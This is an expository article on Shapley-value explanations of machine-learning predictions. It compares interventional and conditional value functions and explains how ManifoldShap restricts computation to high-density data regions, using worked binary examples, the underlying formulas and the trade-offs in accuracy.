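# Restricting Shapley value computation to high-density regions of the data: what it costs in accuracy

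## How Shapley values explain a prediction, and which inputs they require

Shapley values explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's input features. A feature is one entry of the input, such as an applicant's age or income, and its share, called its attribution, measures how far it moved the prediction up or down. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, describes Shapley values as a default tool for this kind of explanation.

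Computing Shapley values requires running the model on artificial inputs, which keep some of the original feature values and replace the rest. Many of these inputs resemble nothing in the model's training data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes ManifoldShap, a variant that changes one step of the calculation by keeping only the artificial inputs that fall where the data are dense.

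### The gap between a prediction and the average

A model $f$ takes an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns the prediction $f(x)$ to be explained. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how much a feature mattered makes sense only once someone has specified what the input might have been instead. A common choice is to compare $f(x)$ with the average prediction over the data, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where $X$ is a random input from the data. This average is the baseline, and the attributions divide the gap $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ among the features.

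Taufiq and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts salaries. If it predicts 52,000 for one person and 40,000 on average, an attribution of 5,000 for age means that age accounts for 5,000 of the 12,000 difference. An attribution is negative if the feature lowered the prediction.

Some methods compare the prediction with one chosen reference input, such as a row of zeros, but zero often has no particular meaning. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show this with a linear model of height, weight and gender. For the same male subject and the same model, gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data code male as 0 and −10 if they code male as 1. Comparing with the average removes this discrepancy.

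### The formula

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve together. Hart (2008) writes in *Shapley Value* that it has become a central concept of that field, with applications to economic and political models. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". A coalition is a group of players, and a player's marginal worth to it is the amount the group gains when that player joins.

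Chen and colleagues explain Shapley values with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Suppose the company makes 100 with Ann alone, 60 with Ben alone, and 200 with both. If Ann arrives first she adds 100, and if she arrives second she adds 140, so her Shapley value is the average, 120. Ben adds 60 or 100, which averages to 80. The two values add up to the full 200.

For a model, the features take the place of the employees. Let $N=\{1,\dots,d\}$ be the set of all features and let $v(S)$ be the worth of a coalition $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

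$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in worth when feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. The sum runs over every coalition that does not contain $i$, including the empty one. The fraction weights each coalition by the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ such orders out of $d!$. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature coalitions 1/6, and the pair 1/3.

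The weights sum to one, so $\phi_i$ is a weighted average. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe an equivalent procedure that shuffles the features, adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the total, and averages these changes over shuffles. When there are many features, software usually samples coalitions or shuffles, because $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions, which is over a million for twenty features.

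### Why a model needs a value function

Unlike a company, which has a profit even on a day when only Ann comes in, a model has no output for an input with only the age filled in. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* that the model is undefined on partial input, so $v(S)$ does not exist until someone supplies a rule for it, called the value function.

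The two value functions that matter most here are both computed by keeping the coalition's features at their values in $x$, filling in the remaining features from some probability distribution, running the model on the result, and averaging over many fillings. Each full input made this way is called a completion and is written $(x_S,X_{\bar S})$, where $x_S$ is the coalition's values and $X_{\bar S}$ is the remaining features. The key choice is the distribution that supplies $X_{\bar S}$, which the Shapley formula does not specify.

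Game theorists have proved that the Shapley value is the only division with certain desirable properties, but the proof assumes the value function $v$ has already been chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi show that different value functions lead to very different attributions for the same model and input. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this family.

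The conditional value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S].$$

Here the values of the missing features come from their distribution among inputs that share the coalition's values. If the coalition contains only a height of six feet, the missing weights are drawn from six-foot people. One could average the model's predictions over all rows of the data that match $x$ on the coalition, but there may be almost no such rows. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, whose exact height perhaps nobody else in the data shares. Practitioners therefore estimate the conditional distribution, for instance by assuming that the data are Gaussian, or train a second model to predict the conditional average directly.

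The interventional value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)].$$

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, denotes setting a variable to a chosen value rather than observing its value. For example, observing that someone is heavy gives evidence about their waist measurement, but typing a higher number into a model's weight field doesn't change the waist field.

Janzing and colleagues apply the operator to the second of these situations. They separate the real features of a person from the numbers that go into the program, and treat only those numbers as causes of the output. Since one can change any of the numbers without touching the others, setting $X_S$ by hand leaves the remaining inputs with the distribution they have in the data as a whole, their marginal distribution. The definition then reduces to

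$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],\qquad X_{\bar S}\sim p(X_{\bar S}).$$

This is easy to compute by overwriting the coalition's columns in a row of the data with the values from $x$, running the model, repeating for other rows and averaging the outputs. Overwriting breaks the dependence between the coalition and the remaining features but preserves the dependence among the remaining features, because their values all come from the same row.

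The simplification requires that each input can be changed without changing the others. Taufiq and colleagues note that other researchers have applied the do-operator to the real-world features, where changing one may change another. In that case, the filled-in values must follow the causal relations among the features.

Terminology varies between papers. Interventional Shapley values are often called marginal Shapley values, as in *shapr* (2025), the paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses "observational" for conditional.

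*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) is the source of some of the confusion. It introduced SHAP, the best-known version of the method, and defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Because that expectation is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee approximated it by assuming independent features, which gives the interventional calculation. Gnasso reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for tree-based models, use the interventional version by default.

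Researchers disagree even on which version is the usual one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional formulation as standard. Which one is right is a separate dispute, and it does not arise if the features are independent. The coalition's values then carry no information about the other features, so both definitions give the same number.

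### Efficiency, sensitivity and symmetry

Taufiq and colleagues list three properties that an attribution should have.

Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, $\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Both value functions satisfy it. When features are added to the coalition one at a time, in any order, the changes in $v$ sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ because the intermediate values cancel. The full coalition has $v(N)=f(x)$ because no features need to be filled in, and the empty coalition has $v(\emptyset)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ because every feature comes from the data.

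Sensitivity means that a feature receives zero attribution if the model's output never depends on it. Sundararajan and Najmi call this requirement "dummy". Interventional Shapley values satisfy it when the inputs can be adjusted independently, because overwriting a column that has no effect on the output leaves every completion's prediction unchanged, so $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$. Conditional Shapley values can violate it, because fixing a feature that the model does not use can still change the distribution of a feature that it does use.

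Symmetry requires that two features receive equal attributions if they have equal values in $x$ and swapping their values never changes the model's output. Whether the attributions are equal also depends on the data distribution. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi in which $f=x_1+x_2$ and the two features are independent, each equal to 1 or 2. Feature 1 equals 2 with probability $p$ and feature 2 with probability $q$. At the input $(2,2)$ the attributions are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ unless $p=q$. Janzing and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because the feature whose value is further from its average contributes more to the deviation from the average prediction.

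Game theory guarantees that Shapley values satisfy sensitivity with respect to the value function $v$, but a user cares about sensitivity with respect to the model $f$. Under the conditional definition, Shapley values can fail the latter because $v$ can change when feature $i$ joins even if $f$ does not depend on it.

### A worked example with two binary features

Taufiq and colleagues compare the two definitions on a pair of binary features, where the second copies the first with some probability, which we set to 0.9. The four possible inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ have probabilities $p(0,0)=p(1,1)=0.45$ and $p(0,1)=p(1,0)=0.05$, so each feature is 1 half the time. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which does not depend on $x_2$, and the input to explain is $(1,1)$. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the Shapley values divide a difference of 0.5 between the two features.

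There are four coalitions. The table gives the completions for each, with their probabilities, and the resulting $v(S)$.

| Coalition $S$ | Interventional completions | $v(S)$ | Conditional completions | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) 0.45; (1,1) 0.45; (0,1) 0.05; (1,0) 0.05 | 0.5 | the same | 0.5 |
| $\{1\}$ | (1,0) 0.5; (1,1) 0.5 | 1 | (1,0) 0.1; (1,1) 0.9 | 1 |
| $\{2\}$ | (0,1) 0.5; (1,1) 0.5 | 0.5 | (0,1) 0.1; (1,1) 0.9 | 0.9 |
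| $\{1,2\}$ | (1,1) 1 | 1 | the same | 1 |

Only coalition $\{2\}$ has a different worth under the two definitions. Under the interventional definition, fixing $x_2=1$ does not change the distribution of $x_1$, so the average output stays at 0.5. Under the conditional definition, $x_2=1$ raises the probability that $x_1=1$ to $0.45/0.50=0.9$, so the average output also rises to 0.9.

With two features there are two orders of joining, each with weight 1/2. The interventional Shapley values are

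$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)\bigr]=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.$$

The conditional Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.9)\bigr]=0.3,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.9-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.2.$$

Both pairs sum to 0.5, as efficiency requires. Chen and colleagues give a shortcut for linear models, in which the interventional value of feature $i$ is its coefficient times the difference between $x_i$ and its mean. Here this gives $1\times(1-0.5)=0.5$ and $0\times(1-0.5)=0$, which matches the interventional pair.

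The conditional Shapley values depend on how often the features agree. If they agree with probability $p$, feature 2 receives $\tfrac12(p-\tfrac12)$ at this input. This is zero when the features are unrelated ($p=0.5$). When they always agree ($p=1$), the case Janzing and colleagues worked out, both features receive 0.25. The interventional values are 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2 for every $p$.

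With real data, too, a feature the model doesn't use can have a nonzero conditional Shapley value. Chen and colleagues used records of 25,535 people from a US health survey to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which was not in the model, had an interventional Shapley value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it correlates with features in the model.

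### Completions that the data rarely or never contain

For the coalition $\{2\}$, the interventional calculation comes to

$$v(\{2\})=\tfrac12 f(0,1)+\tfrac12 f(1,1).$$

The interventional calculation gives the pair $(0,1)$ half the weight, although only 5% of the data look like that. Among inputs with $x_2=1$, the pair makes up 10%, which is its weight in the conditional calculation. A tighter correlation does not reduce the interventional weight, because the calculation fills in $x_1$ without using the value of $x_2$. Even if the two features always agreed, so that $(0,1)$ never occurred in the data, $f(0,1)$ would still have half the weight in the interventional $v(\{2\})$.

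An input like this is off-manifold, meaning that it lies in a region with little or no training data. The term comes from geometry, where a manifold can be a curved surface inside a larger space. Papers often call the region that the data occupy the data manifold. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) defines off-manifold inputs more narrowly, as "combinations of values that could never occur in reality". The pair $(0,1)$ occurs one time in twenty, so whether it counts as off-manifold depends on the cutoff. With a minimum probability of 0.1, for example, the pairs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are inside the region and the other two are outside.

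Off-manifold completions come from coalitions that contain some but not all of the features. The empty coalition uses whole rows from the data, and the full coalition gives $x$ itself. For any other coalition, the interventional calculation combines values from two inputs, and the result can look very odd when there are many related features. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a handwritten digit. They keep a coalition of its pixels and fill in the rest from other images in the dataset, which produces jumbles of unrelated strokes.

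In the binary example, discarding the two rare pairs from the interventional calculation gives each feature a restricted Shapley value of 0.25, even though the model uses only the first feature.

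## Why exclude inputs that the data do not support

The restriction can give an attribution of 0.25 to a feature that the model ignores, which looks like a mistake. The usual reason to accept this is that models are trained and tested only on inputs like those in the data, so their outputs at a pair such as $(0,1)$ go unchecked. Two models can agree on all inputs like those in the data and still differ at such pairs. Interventional Shapley values depend on the outputs at these pairs, so they can differ between two models that no test on the data could tell apart.

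### What training leaves undetermined

Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the rows of a dataset, and testing measures its error on other rows from the same source. If the source never produces a certain combination of values, neither step checks the model's output for that combination. The model still returns a number, which depends on how the learning method extrapolates.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied this for permutation importance, a measure that shuffles one feature's column and records how much the model's error rises. Shuffling creates the same kind of artificial input as the interventional calculation does for a coalition that lacks only that feature. Hooker and Mentch generated 200 points with two features whose correlation was 0.9, and an outcome equal to the first feature plus a little noise. They trained a random forest, which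 averages the predictions of many decision trees, and repeated this 100 times. Where there were data, the forest's output followed the first feature, as it should, but in the corners without data, where one feature is high and the other low, it depended on both.

This happens because each tree divides the plane into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one. A rectangle that covers the corner with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$ must extend far enough to include some training points, and these lie where both features are high or both are low. The correct prediction in that corner is high, but a tree whose rectangle extends toward the points where both are low predicts a low value.

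Neural networks went wrong in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on this kind of data, the outputs varied far more between networks in regions without data than in regions with data.

Later papers extend the point to Shapley values, often citing the journal version of this work, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021). For example, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) lists SHAP among the measures that force a model to extrapolate. Its examples of what shuffling can produce include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

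Some models extrapolate well, though. In another simulation, Hooker and Mentch made the outcome a weighted sum of ten features and gave two of them a correlation of 0.9. Forests and neural networks ranked these two above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear models ranked all ten correctly. If the true relationship and the model are both linear, the weights learned from the data give sensible outputs even for inputs the data do not support, so excluding those inputs removes no unreliable outputs. Hooker and Mentch conclude that permutation misleads only when a flexible model is fitted to dependent features, but add that this is very common.

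### Models that agree on every row

Even a linear model is undetermined if the dependence is perfect. Suppose that the two binary features of the earlier example always agree, so that the data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Then $x_1-x_2$ is zero on every row, and adding any multiple of it to a model changes nothing that a test could detect. Every model of the form

$$f_c(x_1,x_2)=x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$$

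returns 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$. The shortcut for linear models gives the interventional Shapley values at $(1,1)$ as $\phi_1=(1+c)/2$ and $\phi_2=-c/2$.

| $c$ | Model | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | $11x_1-10x_2$ | 11 | −10 | 5.5 | −5 |

The efficiency property requires the two features' attributions to sum to 0.5, but the data do not constrain how that total is divided between them. If the calculation leaves out $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, each feature receives 0.25 regardless of $c$.

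This matters in practice even when the dependence is imperfect. If the features agree on 99.9% of rows, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ on average on one row in a test set of 1,000, so their measured accuracy is almost identical. The interventional values of the two features at $(1,1)$ are still 0.5 and 0 for the model $x_1$, and 0 and 0.5 for the model $x_2$.

Frye and colleagues state the general case, in which $n$ features depend, apart from noise, on only $d$ underlying quantities, so the data satisfy $n-d$ equations like $x_1-x_2=0$. Adding a multiple of the left side of any of these equations to any of the model's $n$ inputs doesn't change its output on the data. This gives an $n(n-d)$-dimensional family of models that are indistinguishable on the data but have different interventional Shapley values. They also cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who showed that someone can make a Shapley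 value audit misleading by changing how the model behaves away from the data.

A defender of interventional values can reply that the deployed model is a program defined for every input, and that anyone with access can run it at $(0,1)$ and see the output. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different programs, so attributions that differ between them reflect a real difference. Gnasso, who works with conditional values, grants that interventional values have a principled causal reading and that the choice between the two kinds remains unsettled.

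This reply is correct about the program, and a developer who wants to know which inputs the code reads should not discard evidence about that. But many people who ask for an explanation want to know how the model treats cases like theirs, and they may take an attribution of −5 as a fact about such cases. In the third row of the table, the −5 comes entirely from outputs of 11 and −10 at inputs that nobody has ever seen. The argument for excluding such inputs still applies for these people, as a claim about what they want explained.

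### When attributions carry no information about the data

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proves a theorem about this problem. It considers a user who knows the model's function class, has seen its prediction at one input $x$, and then receives an explanation of that prediction. The explanation is informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other data. More exactly, for a large enough random sample, there must be a positive chance that the explanation rules out some set of predictions on that sample that the prediction at $x$ had left possible.

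Their Proposition 6.1 applies this test to interventional SHAP on a grid. The grid divides each side of the unit cube into $k$ equal intervals, giving $k^d$ cells for $d$ features. The model can be any function that is constant on each cell, with values between −1 and 1. If the data have positive density everywhere in the cube, interventional SHAP is informative. A large sample can include a point from every cell, and the predictions at those points then determine the whole function, including its average. By efficiency, the total of the attributions reveals that average and rules out every function with a different average. The proof uses only this total, so it does not show that the division among the features gives the user any information.

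The result reverses with two features when all the data lie evenly along the diagonal $x_1=x_2$. Günther and colleagues assume here that the user already knows the average prediction is zero, so the user learns nothing new from the total. They prove that interventional SHAP is then fully uninformative, meaning that the explanation rules out no predictions on the data that were possible before it.

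A grid with three intervals per side shows why. Write $f_{ij}$ for the output when $x_1$ is in interval $i$ and $x_2$ is in interval $j$. The data reach only the cells $f_{11}$, $f_{22}$ and $f_{33}$. Suppose that $x$ lies in the last of these and the prediction there is 0.6. The attribution of feature 1 works out as

$$\phi_1=0.3+\tfrac16\,(f_{31}+f_{32}-f_{13}-f_{23}),$$

and feature 2 receives the rest of the 0.6. No data point ever falls in any of the four cells in the bracket. Depending on their values, $\phi_1$ can be anything from about −0.37 to 0.97. Meanwhile the outputs in the other two diagonal cells could be −0.6 and 0, or 0.2 and −0.8, or any other permitted pair that brings the average to zero. Since the bracket and the diagonal can vary separately, $\phi_1$ gives no clue about which pair is right.

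The proof assumes that the data leave the off-diagonal cells completely empty and that the user knows nothing about how the model behaves from one cell to the next. A user who knew that the model was smooth or simple could rule out more. Günther and colleagues also show that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, interventional SHAP is uninformative even if the data have positive density everywhere. The attributions depend only on the average prediction and on inputs that share at least one exact value with $x$. A random sample of continuous data almost never contains such an input, and a deep enough tree can take any values on the sample without changing the attributions. Keeping the calculation inside the data region therefore cannot make attributions informative for arbitrarily complex models, but limiting the depth of the trees makes them informative again.

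### How common unsupported completions are

The diagonal is an extreme case, so it matters how often ordinary datasets come close to it. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) counted impossible combinations in relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Developers usually merge these tables before training a model, and the merged table no longer records the rules that relate its columns.

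In the loan example, an applicant's age determines the value in the life stage column, and age 35 always goes with "middle". To explain a prediction for a 35-year-old, the interventional calculation may keep the age and copy everything else from a 63-year-old, which creates a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

A rule like this, in which the values of one or more columns determine the value of another, is called a functional dependency. Lee and colleagues took some dependencies from the design of the database and from the query that merged the tables. They also searched the merged data for dependencies in which at most two columns determine another, and kept only those that no row broke. In their basic setting, a coalition counts as a violation if it breaks at least one of these dependencies.

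Across five datasets, an average of 64 to 74% of coalitions were violations, depending on which of three standard sampling methods was used. These methods favour coalitions of different sizes.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Dependencies | Coalitions in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Employee Access | 32,769 | 9 | 4 | 51–56% |
| Churn | 5,000 | 20 | 29 | 93–98% |
| Churn Modelling | 10,000 | 11 | 45 | 85–95% |
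| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 6 | 19–22% |
| MovieLens 20M | 20,000,264 | 5 | 3 | 72–99% |

The average rose to between 82 and 93% when Lee and colleagues added rules based on identifiers that the merging had dropped, such as customer numbers. The share varies a great deal with the data, and was only about 5% under the basic setting for UW-CSE, a small university database outside these five.

These counts roughly indicate how many completions lie off the manifold. Lee and colleagues warn that some of the rules may hold only because the sample is small. If a pair of values occurs in only one row, it determines every other column in the sample, so a possible completion can count as a violation. A completion can also satisfy every rule and still be extremely rare, such as a very tall person with a very low weight.

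A high count of violations also does not mean the explanation is far off, because the model's output may be similar for impossible and possible inputs. Lee and colleagues compared the three top-ranked features with and without their basic constraints, using a distance that is 0 if the two sets match and 1 if they share no features. The average distance was 0.30 for Churn Modelling, where nearly all coalitions were violations, and 0.39 for German Credit, where about a fifth were.

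Frye and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the effect is large. It has 20 features that normally all stay close to one shared value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of rows, the outliers, the first five features are close to the opposite value. An outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly. An explanation of an outlier counted as wrong unless those five features received the five largest attributions. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when the features had very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley values had a much lower error rate.

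The errors arose because combining values from two rows often creates a new outlier, even if the coalition contains none of the first five features. The detector is arguably right to flag these mixtures, since they break the usual pattern. Completions that the data do not support can therefore distort an explanation even if the model's outputs for them are reasonable.

### Unusual inputs and changing data

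The argument so far assumes that the model will receive the same kind of input in use as in training. But users make typing errors, some belong to groups that the training data barely cover, and some submit odd combinations of values on purpose. The model's output in sparse regions affects all of these users. A method that evaluates the model only inside the data region cannot explain a prediction made outside it, so it cannot show how the model handles strange inputs.

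However, this objection does not justify the weights in the interventional calculation. In the binary example, $f(0,1)$ has half the weight in $v(\{2\})$ no matter how rare the pair is. The existence of unusual users is a weak reason to let such pairs determine the attribution for an applicant with an ordinary input.

Distribution shift, a change in the data after training, is a more serious objection. Suppose that two features always agree because of a company policy. If the company drops the policy, the pairs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ begin to appear, and the models $x_1$ and $x_2$, which no earlier test could tell apart, now give different outputs for real people. The interventional values of 0.5 and 0 would have shown in advance which feature the model uses, while the restricted values of 0.25 and 0.25 would not. Anyone who expects dependencies to break has good reason to keep the interventional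 calculation, although it shows only what the model would output for the new inputs, not whether those outputs would be good.

Interventional completions also simulate only one kind of change, in which the features inside the coalition become independent of those outside it. A real shift usually breaks some dependencies and preserves others. For example, a new policy might remove the dependence between two features of a loan application, but as long as the lender defines life stage by age, no future applicant will be 35 with the life stage "older".

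## The restricted value function: definition, computation and guarantees

ManifoldShap keeps the Shapley formula and changes only the value function. Completions still come from the interventional distribution, but only those inside a chosen region $Z$, the retained region, count. Taufiq and colleagues define the worth of a coalition as

$$v_Z(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z].$$

The calculation first fixes the coalition's features and fills in the others, then checks whether the completed input lies in $Z$. The order matters because two ordinary rows can combine into an unusual input, which deleting rows from sparse regions beforehand would not prevent.

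### Conditions on the retained region

The usual choice of $Z$ is the set of inputs whose density exceeds a threshold, $D_\varepsilon=\{x:p(x)>\varepsilon\}$, but the definition allows any region in which the user cares about the model's behaviour. It imposes three conditions: $Z$ is an open set, it contains $x$, and for every coalition an interventional completion has a positive probability of landing in it. That probability is the retained share,

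$$q(S)=\mathbb{P}(X\in Z\mid do(X_S=x_S)).$$

The method can explain a point $x$ only if $x$ lies in $Z$. The full coalition has only one completion, $x$ itself, so if $x$ is outside $Z$, there is nothing to average and the attributions are undefined. If $Z$ holds 99% of the data, one applicant in a hundred gets no explanation.

When the data have a continuous density that is positive at $x$, the other two conditions ensure that $q(S)$ is positive. An open set that contains $x$ also contains a small ball around $x$, and a completion falls in that ball whenever its filled-in values are close enough to those of $x$.

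The retained share can be zero if $Z$ has no thickness. Suppose two continuous features are always equal and $Z$ is the line $x_1=x_2$. Once $x_1$ is fixed, a randomly drawn $x_2$ matches it with probability zero. Replacing the line with a narrow band solves this, but the result can depend on the band's shape, however narrow it is. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) discusses a standard example with two independent Gaussian variables, where requiring their difference to be almost zero gives a different distribution from requiring their ratio to be almost one, although both conditions shrink to the same line. A user whose data obey exact equations therefore has to choose how to measure closeness to them.

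### Computing the value by discarding completions

The definition describes an average over the interventional distribution after cutting away everything outside $Z$. The density of what remains is

$$p_Z(y)=\frac{p(y\mid do(X_S=x_S))\,\mathbb{1}(y\in Z)}{q(S)},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(y\in Z)$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and dividing by $q(S)$ makes the total probability one again. Multiplying by $f(y)$ and integrating gives the ratio form, which is Lemma 1 of Taufiq and colleagues:

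$$v_Z(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,\mathbb{1}(X\in Z)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]}{q(S)}.$$

If each model input can be set independently, both the numerator and the denominator are averages over rows of data. One builds the completions as in the interventional calculation, drops those outside $Z$, and averages the model's outputs on the rest. A trained classifier is usually used to identify the completions in $Z$.

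Taufiq and colleagues point out that, apart from training this classifier, the calculation takes no more compute than the interventional one. It processes no more rows, but fewer of them contribute to the result. Of $n$ rows, about $nq(S)$ are retained, so the average is noisier, and with probability $(1-q(S))^n$ none are retained. For a retained share $q(S)$ of 1% and 100 rows, that probability is 37%.

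Rejection sampling avoids empty averages by drawing until a completion is accepted. The algorithm estimates the attribution of one feature $i$ as follows.

1. Put the features in random order, and let $S$ be the set of those that come before $i$.
2. Keep the values of $x$ for $S$ and for $i$, and fill in the rest from the interventional distribution, for example from a random row of data. If the completion is outside $Z$, draw again until one is inside.
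3. Do the same with only $S$ kept, so that the value of $i$ is also filled in.
4. Run the model on the two accepted completions and record the first output minus the second.
5. Repeat these steps $m$ times and average the recorded differences.

Random orders give each coalition its Shapley weight, so the average is an unbiased estimate of $\phi_i$.

Each draw in the third step succeeds with probability $q(S)$, so an accepted completion takes $1/q(S)$ draws on average. In the second step it takes $1/q(S\cup\{i\})$. In the loan example, suppose $S$ contains only the age, 35, and $Z$ excludes every row with the wrong life stage. A draw can then succeed only if the donor row has the life stage "middle". If a fifth of applicants have that life stage, an accepted completion takes at least five draws on average. If the retained share is one in a thousand, it takes a thousand draws on average. Each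 draw requires only the membership test, and the model runs only on accepted completions.

The separate draws in the second and third steps add noise. The ordinary interventional calculation can use the same row for both completions, so that a feature the model ignores contributes exactly zero in every repetition. Under the restriction, a row may give an acceptable completion in one step but not in the other, so the calculation can no longer rely on this cancellation.

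Taufiq and colleagues also suggest training a surrogate model that takes the coalition's values and predicts the restricted average. Its training examples come from rejection sampling, but once trained, it returns $v_Z(S)$ in a single step.

Practitioners also use surrogates for conditional Shapley values. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that a conditional surrogate that fits a finite dataset perfectly only reproduces the average over rows that match the coalition's values exactly. With continuous features, this is often a single row. The restricted surrogate avoids this problem because one can pair the same coalition values with as many new completions as needed.

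### The binary example, completed

In the binary example, the two features agree 90% of the time, the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and the input to explain is $(1,1)$. Let $Z$ contain only the two common pairs, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

| Coalition $S$ | Completions inside $Z$ | Retained share $q(S)$ | $v_Z(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) and (1,1), equally likely | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $\{1\}$ | (1,1) | 0.5 | 1 |
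| $\{2\}$ | (1,1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\{1,2\}$ | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

The restricted Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.25.$$

The second feature gets its credit from the coalition $\{2\}$. Setting $x_2=1$ does not affect the model's output, but it rules out the completion $x_1=0$ because $(0,1)$ is outside $Z$. The only completion left has $x_1=1$.

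A general result of Taufiq and colleagues implies the equal split without calculation. Two features with equal values in $x$ receive equal attributions if swapping them leaves the density, the region $Z$ and the model's output on $Z$ unchanged. Swapping the features turns the model $x_1$ into the model $x_2$, but both return the same values on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

The result depends on the cut-off but not on the exact correlation. If the features agreed 99% of the time and $Z$ contained the same two pairs, both values would still be 0.25. If the cut-off were below 0.05, all four pairs would be in $Z$, and the attributions would return to the interventional 0.5 and 0. Raising the cut-off from just below 0.05 to just above it therefore shifts half of the first feature's credit to the second.

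### A different baseline

Interventional attributions sum to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. For restricted Shapley values, the efficiency property becomes

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X\in Z].$$

The full coalition still gives $f(x)$, but the empty coalition now gives the average prediction over the retained part of the data.

The baseline remains 0.5 in the binary example, but it changes if the model's average prediction in sparse regions differs from its average elsewhere. In the salary model, the overall average prediction is 40,000. If $Z$ leaves out 5% of people, whose average prediction is 116,000, the average over everyone else is 36,000. For the person with a predicted salary of 52,000, the attributions must then sum to 16,000 instead of 12,000. A feature's attribution can therefore grow solely because the comparison group has changed, which matters when comparing restricted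 values with interventional ones.

For a fixed $Z$, restricted values are also linear in the model. For example, if a prediction is the average of two models' outputs, each feature's attribution is the average of its attributions for the two models.

### Robustness to changes in the model

The restriction should prevent model behaviour in untested regions from affecting the explanation. Two definitions of this requirement both compare the value functions of two models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, for the same data and input $x$.

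Yeh and colleagues allow the models to differ more where the density is lower. They call a value function strong $T$-robust if

$$|f_1(y)-f_2(y)|\,p(y)\le\delta\ \text{ for all }y\quad\Longrightarrow\quad |v_{f_1}(S)-v_{f_2}(S)|\le T\delta\ \text{ for all }S.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, the two outputs may differ by 0.01 where the density is 1, and by 1 where it is 0.01.

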